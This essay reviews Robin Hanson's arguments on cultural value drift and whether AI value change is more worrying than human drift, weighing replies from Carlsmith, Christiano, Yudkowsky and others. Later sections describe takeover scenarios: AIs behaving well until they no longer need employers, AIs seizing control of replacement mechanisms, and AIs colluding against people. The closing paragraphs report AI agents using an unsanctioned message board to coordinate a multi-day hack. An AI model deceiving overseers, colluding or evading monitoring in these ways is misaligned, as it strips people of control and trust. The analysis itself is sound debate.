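On Overcoming Bias, Hanson has described three levels at which people could act. They could reverse particular trends, restore the conditions that cultural evolution needs, or change the institutions that govern the whole process. The interviewer went through several options and found an obstacle to each. New communities would need to be insular enough to keep their children from leaving, and most people hate cults. Governments could try to shape their national cultures, but earlier attempts often had terrifying results.

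Hanson would also let markets run more of what custom now runs. Critics say capitalism is too short-sighted for this, a problem he blames on the law. He says a nineteenth-century British court ruling stopped foundations from simply reinvesting their money forever. Without such limits, he thinks, foundations would grow until interest rates fell to the growth rate of the economy. A benefit worth $1 million in a century justifies spending about $7,600 today at 5 percent interest, but about $138,000 at 2 percent, so lower rates would give investors much more reason to care about distant descendants.

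Hanson wrote about the subject repeatedly in September and October 2026. One post traces moral authority from tradition to prices, and another is titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. In *Directed Culture Trials*, he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". So he does not want to leave the correction to the old form of natural selection.

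Any trial needs a measure of success. A reader of Overcoming Bias observed that a bridge either stands or falls, whereas people disagree about whether morality should aim at survival, democratic approval, market success or philosophical insight. A trial that counted surviving grandchildren might favour a very different culture from one that counted inventions, so whoever chose the measure would make much of the moral decision in advance.

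### Is adaptive change good change?

Hanson's two positions may be consistent if he judges changes in values by whether they are adaptive and cares little about how close they stay to ours. Ems would compete intensely, so clans and firms with harmful norms would lose out, whereas our own culture faces no such pressure. This would also explain why he dislikes a long reflection, which would suspend competition for centuries. The explanation isn't perfect, because an em population copied from a few hundred people might itself have very little variety.

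But it is hard to see why being adaptive should make a change good. Farming was adaptive, yet it left early farmers worse fed and sicker. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic who had heard Hanson speak in 2024 pointed out that if the Amish replace us, selection is working as it should, and asked from whose point of view that would be bad.

Hanson answered in the comments that we would lose things we value if our culture fell, so we have reason to prevent its fall, just as Romans who liked their culture did. On this view, adaptiveness is a way to keep what we value. He told the interviewer that he holds truth-seeking sacred but expects it to be discarded once innovation falls and population again presses on resources. This suggests he does not think that whatever wins is good.

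The interviewer suspected that the argument was circular, because we want to protect parts of our culture from selection, yet that wish is supposed to be killing the culture. It need not be circular, since a society could give up the norms that keep births low in order to save its science, if it knew which norms it could spare. Another commenter offered a defence that doesn't depend on anyone's particular values, comparing drift to a build-up of harmful mutations that makes a culture worse at getting whatever it wants. That may be true of some norms, but contraception helps people get what they want while lowering their fertility.

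Hanson's answer brings him closer to Alexander than their exchange suggested, since both now want to protect things they happen to love. It also raises a difficulty, because Hanson lists the loss of liberal values among the drawbacks of an Amish future but expects ems to be less liberal too. The relevant difference is probably growth. The Amish path leads through centuries of decline with little innovation, whereas ems would build a vast economy with a decent chance of going further. Hanson's positions are consistent if he most values a long, growing and inventive civilisation and would give up many present norms for it. People who care less about size and growth have no reason to do the same.

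In 2018 Hanson was resigned to all forms of value drift, but he is now looking for a cure for one of them. In a post called *Betrayed by Culture*, he wrote that he would stay loyal to his loved ones but "can't stay loyal to my culture".

### Harmful norms other than low fertility

Hanson needs examples of harmful norms other than low fertility, because otherwise he could drop his theory of drift and argue for more births. The other examples are much less clear. The interviewer suggests that mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness may also result from drift. When Hanson polled people about bad trends, he was surprised by how many chose complex law and tolerance of mental problems. A commenter replied that whether such tolerance is harmful depends on the kind of problem. A reader of Overcoming Bias proposed, as another example, the over-protection of children, who have never been safer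 away from home.

Any of these might make people's lives worse, but that does not show that they make a culture less likely to survive. This is hard to check if, as Hanson argues, nearly everyone belongs to one culture, because there are few others to compare it with. Fertility is the exception, because births are easy to count and the Amish and Haredim provide a comparison. One reader of Overcoming Bias asked Hanson to point out drift in other cultures, where an audience might see it more easily. In Overcoming Bias' *Culture-Oriented History*, Hanson feared that he was not well qualified to work out what drift implies for history and current affairs.

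Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, instead blames the loss of variety on too much selection. Tan argues that under competition, people and organisations chase measurable stand-ins for their goals, and those who do it best crowd out everyone else, leaving the world with less of the variety it needs to adapt later. Both accounts could be right, since selection might be very strong among firms, songs and academic papers but weak among whole cultures. But if Tan is right about markets, leaving marriage and schooling to them could give us fewer ways of raising children than we have now.

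## Should changed values in AI worry us more than changed values in people?

An em would begin as a copy of a particular person, but most AI systems don't. Many people who could tolerate grandchildren with very strange values think an AI with equally strange values would be a catastrophe. Hanson has argued since 2012 that this double standard is mostly a mistake.

### How the argument developed

Hanson's 2012 comment answered Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had warned that an AI much smarter than people could be disastrous unless its designers gave it the right goals. He recast their worry as a conflict between generations, which gets worse when values change faster. He thought they wanted far too much control over their descendants, although he admitted their approach deserved to be considered alongside other responses.

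In *On Value Drift* (2018), Hanson wrote that he expected machines to outcompete people for jobs but did not see why this would make value drift much worse. By 2023 he was accusing people who worried about AI of "othering" AIs, which means treating them as alien and threatening because they are different. In an essay from that April, excerpted by Panickssery (2023) in *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*, he attributed this othering partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind. Hanson (2026) repeated the accusation in September in *Don't Other AIs*, a post that opens with a request to the chatbot Grok to summarise how people usually "other" one another.

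Hanson argues roughly that human culture can already make people want an enormous range of things. AIs will start out in roles that people used to fill, and their makers will give them much of human culture so that they fit in. He concludes that AIs are our descendants, not invaders, and that any argument for condemning every AI whose values might change also applies to every human descendant whose values might change.

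In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) restates the charge of othering more precisely. In his version, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to want things that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both expectations, and if he is right, the extra fear is only favouritism towards our own group.

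Carlsmith replies that fear of difference is sometimes sensible. If Bob differs from you because he likes to murder people, you have good reason to keep power away from him. Carlsmith also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known of the people Hanson is criticising, cares about the welfare of AIs and does not mind that they run on silicon. Prejudice against artificial minds therefore doesn't explain Yudkowsky's fear, though it may explain some other people's.

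### Are human values as malleable as an AI's?

Hanson debated these questions in 2023 with the AI researcher Katja Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggested that an AI could have any values at all, whereas people are limited by being a particular kind of animal. Hanson answered that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, agrees with Grace. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems need not have these biases. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that children mostly turn out well behaved because the structure of the brain constrains what they learn from their parents, so an AI without that structure could learn something quite different from the same upbringing.

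Hanson concedes part of this in a passage of *On Value Drift* that Garfinkel quotes. He grants that AIs could in principle have any values, but expects the values of early AIs to stay close to ours because those AIs will do jobs similar to ours. He adds that genetic engineering will loosen the limits on human values, and that editing could do the same for ems. His comparison therefore works better for people who have altered their own biology than for the ordinary grandchildren most readers will have in mind.

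History gives some support to the idea that the values of unmodified people stay within limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who expects AI to destroy everything he values, told Hanson in another of the debates that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. If he would accept most past societies, human values have not yet changed very much by his standards.

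But Garfinkel also thinks technology has caused much of the wandering so far. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. Like Assadi, he doubts that any generation facing strong competition has really chosen the future. So he finds it misleading to say that AI would make humanity "lose control", though he thinks AI could turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by foragers' standards.

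He suggests clearer worries in its place. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives, they might be unusually unhappy with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. All three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. This supports Hanson's view that value drift is a wider problem than AI, but not his view that AI adds little to it.

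### Will AIs inherit our culture?

Hanson's fullest account of inheritance is *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay for Quillette in August 2023. He says that because we want AIs to share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and that AIs will tend to pass these on when they help build the next AIs. In the debate with Grace, he compared this to raising children, who first act as if they had our values because adults press them to, and later come to hold them.

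Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this account in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution "trained" our ancestors to find nourishing food, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no nourishment. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might want something that merely resembled helpfulness during training. Once powerful enough, it would pursue that thing and kill us in the process.

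Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this argument proves too much. Natural selection and culture will also change our human descendants in ways we can't predict, and they will also be more powerful than we are. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to be joyless and murderous, and we should prevent them from existing. Hanson also doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds and that training is no guide to what an AI will later want. Nor is he convinced that all our influence must come early, since we might have a long period to watch how AIs behave and reward them accordingly.

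Readers of the review disagreed about how well training lets us predict the values that result. Falk Lieder thought the taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things, and a new product can set off a detector without being useful. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Both could be right, but it would not help an AI developer much to know that some detector will misfire without knowing which one, or whether the result will be harmless like chess or harmful like war.

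Another reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders have selected most dogs for friendliness, and companies similarly try to eliminate AI behaviour that harms users. This is a good reason to expect some success from training. But Boudry's test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction, so the comparison becomes weaker as AIs do more of the designing of their successors.

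Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have humanlike values. A person can do a job well for years while caring only about the salary. An AI could likewise behave well to get more work and access, and its employers might not learn what else it wanted until it no longer needed them.

Grace had a different fear, that successful AIs might have no experiences at all. She would not value a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew. Hanson suggested that if customers want AIs that have experiences, developers will supply them, and he guessed that people would pay at least 5 percent more for a cook or chauffeur that had them. Grace thought people might prefer one without. If she is right, the market that Hanson relies on to pass on our values could eliminate experience, which she values most.

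In the debate, Hanson could find no principle for deciding how much of what we value must survive. He described a ladder of abstraction on which you might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survived, of hip hop if music survived, or even of music if people still enjoyed something complex and skilful. He said that a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him, but he considers a universe full of paperclips a cartoonish extreme that no plausible competition would produce. Carlsmith asks whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better.

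### Are they descendants?

In the Quillette essay, Hanson defines "genes" as whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. He therefore thinks that AIs that carry our culture carry our genes, and that an instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares favouring biological minds over artificial ones to banning people from leaving Earth for fear that space people, having much more room, would eventually dominate and might kill everyone here. Such a ban would not help anyone's lineage, because no space people exist yet and all their potential ancestors live on Earth. In the debate with Mowshowitz, Hanson called groups like Earth's residents "infertile factions". Favouring your family tends to spread your genes or your culture, but favouring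 your generation over later ones does not, and he thinks favouring biological minds is the same kind of error.

Mowshowitz replied that he likes space humans. He would worry only if they lost music, art and everything else he cares about, and then came back to dominate Earth. He treats "artificial" as a warning sign of such losses, and doubts that we know how to make AIs inherit our culture. Hanson's analogy doesn't resolve this doubt, because it depends on AIs inheriting our culture.

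The word "descendant" doesn't settle how we should treat something either. A computer virus is also a product of human minds and culture, and nobody thinks we owe it a future. Even if natural selection favours creatures that care about very different descendants, that only explains why such creatures become common. It gives us no reason to want what they want. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), allows that superintelligent AIs might be "our worthy descendants" and might preserve much of what matters in humanity, but he still sees a significant chance that they would cause our extinction. On his view, nobody should assume in advance that they will be worthy.

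Descendants also do not usually kill their living ancestors. Our successors a thousand years from now may have values that would appal us, but we will have died long before they exist. Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore much stronger against the claim that changed minds would create a worthless future than against the claim that they would kill people alive today.

### Does it matter how fast values change?

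Some people accept Hanson's comparison but say that AI would change values faster. He replies that he doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events. If a society of AIs thinks 1,000 times faster than people do, it goes through a century of its history in about 37 days. If its values change as much in that time as human values did in the last century, Hanson doesn't think the shorter calendar time makes the change worse.

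If you care less about the future the further away it is, it matters a lot whether you measure time by the calendar or by experienced events. Suppose you give each year 2 percent less weight than the year before, so that after a century your concern has fallen to about 13 percent. Measured by the calendar, the AI society's century ends while your concern is still at 99.8 percent, so you should mind its drift far more than a century of human drift. If you measure by experienced events, as Hanson recommended in 2018, you should mind both equally.

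This seems reasonable if the only question is how much to care about distant strangers. But people live through the change in calendar time. At the same speed, a thousand years of AI history fits into one year, so almost everyone alive at the start would still be alive at the end. Unlike any past drift in human values, this would make them live alongside minds as far removed from them as we are from the eleventh century.

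Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also debated Hanson, thought people might accept a change of 1 percent per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very strange. An abrupt takeover, he thought, would leave them little chance to influence whatever replaced them. The same problem affects Hanson's hope that we could spend a long period rewarding good behaviour. If people need a month to notice a problem and agree on a response, the AIs in this example will have had more than 80 years to change.

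### Would the law protect people?

Hanson expects AIs to obey the law for much the same reasons people do. He told Mowshowitz that we don't trust other humans very much either, so we make them compete and we check up on them. He expects roughly the same to work for AIs. Carlsmith doubts that legal and social incentives would still protect people once AIs held most of the "hard power", meaning the ability to use force.

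Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem on the podcast AXRP (2021) by comparing AIs to employees. An employer whose staff embezzle a little money can dismiss them. But if humanity had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees, they might take control of the mechanisms it would need to replace them. Humanity would have no other workforce, and the AIs could stop it from changing course.

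A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs would not form a single side. Smart people could defeat everyone else, but they don't try, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. A plot among AIs would also be risky, since any AI the plotters approached might expose them. A commenter on *Why not wait on AI risk* replied that rivals can still cooperate against a weaker party. European colonial powers fought one another fiercely but still made deals that left out their native allies.

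I find the colonial example more persuasive, because it doesn't require AIs to feel loyalty to one another. It only requires that they gain more from dividing up people's property than from protecting it. The defence makes a sudden coup by one unified mind less likely, but people could also lose their position through many separate bargains.

### What would the ancient Greeks think?

Hanson often reminds people that our ancestors took a risk by letting us exist. If the ancient Greeks had fixed their values forever, we would not be here, and surely we are glad they didn't.

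Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks, after learning the facts and thinking carefully, would be glad that they didn't make us more like them. He thinks our own gladness is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that produced them did not produce somebody with different values. If we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would also be glad that we hadn't interfered.

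The ancient Greeks might have come to approve of our values. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he came to agree, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. In the debates, Mowshowitz expected the average Greek to approve of much of our world after an initial shock, and Aaronson thought Plato might find it ordinary after a decade. Hanson listed changes that might still upset them, such as our neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and family lineage, and self-indulgence.

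Either answer is a problem for Hanson. If the Greeks would approve, human values have changed in ways that earlier humans could endorse, and we would need a reason to expect the same of AI values. If they would be horrified even after careful thought, it is hard to see why we should follow their example and accept a future that would horrify us too. Carlsmith thinks Hanson probably overestimates how horrified they would be, but notes that Hanson needs something like the second answer because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change.

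Hanson could appeal to fairness. When Grace asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what we care about, he said this seemed neither feasible nor fair, and asked why they should not choose what they become. But someone has to create them before they can choose anything. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He admits that brainwashing is a more serious worry in present AI training, which does not create a mind from scratch.

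People can also guide future values without locking in present ones. Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, while ruling out successors who care about nothing of value. Parents do something similar when they raise a child to be honest without deciding what the child will believe at fifty. Hanson said it would have been a mistake in 1960 to constrain all future computers, but he agreed when Grace pointed out that engineers at the time did build the computers they wanted. So he objects to binding all later generations, not to shaping the first one.

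Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort. If human values would drift as far as Hanson thinks even without AI, anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to control future people as well, and Carlsmith finds that conclusion hard to accept.

### Hanson's 2023 premises after three years

In his Quillette essay, Hanson argued that there was no concrete reason to expect a sudden, murderous AI. Part of his case was that AIs were "at least decades" from being able to replace people on most job tasks, and that developers typically monitored AI agents closely and tested them often.

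The first estimate now looks much too long. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the new one. METR also added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. If the four-month pace continued, the length would grow eightfold in a year.

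Most jobs are not programming, however, and models do worse where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which matters to anyone who hopes AI will soon do most of the thinking in a long reflection. So AI cannot yet replace people on most job tasks, but that would remain true for decades only if progress slowed dramatically.

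AI is also speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

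Hanson has long expected some kind of acceleration. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would go through a transition of about a decade, and might then double every few months instead of every fifteen years. METR's findings are about AI research and not the whole economy, but they suggest the transition could begin much sooner than "the next few centuries" implies.

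Recent evidence also counts against his claim about monitoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. Hanson told Mowshowitz that alignment would be fairly easy in the short run and impossible in the long run, and he was relaxed about the long run because he expected the early AIs to start out close to us. The hack is evidence about the short run, where he expected less trouble.
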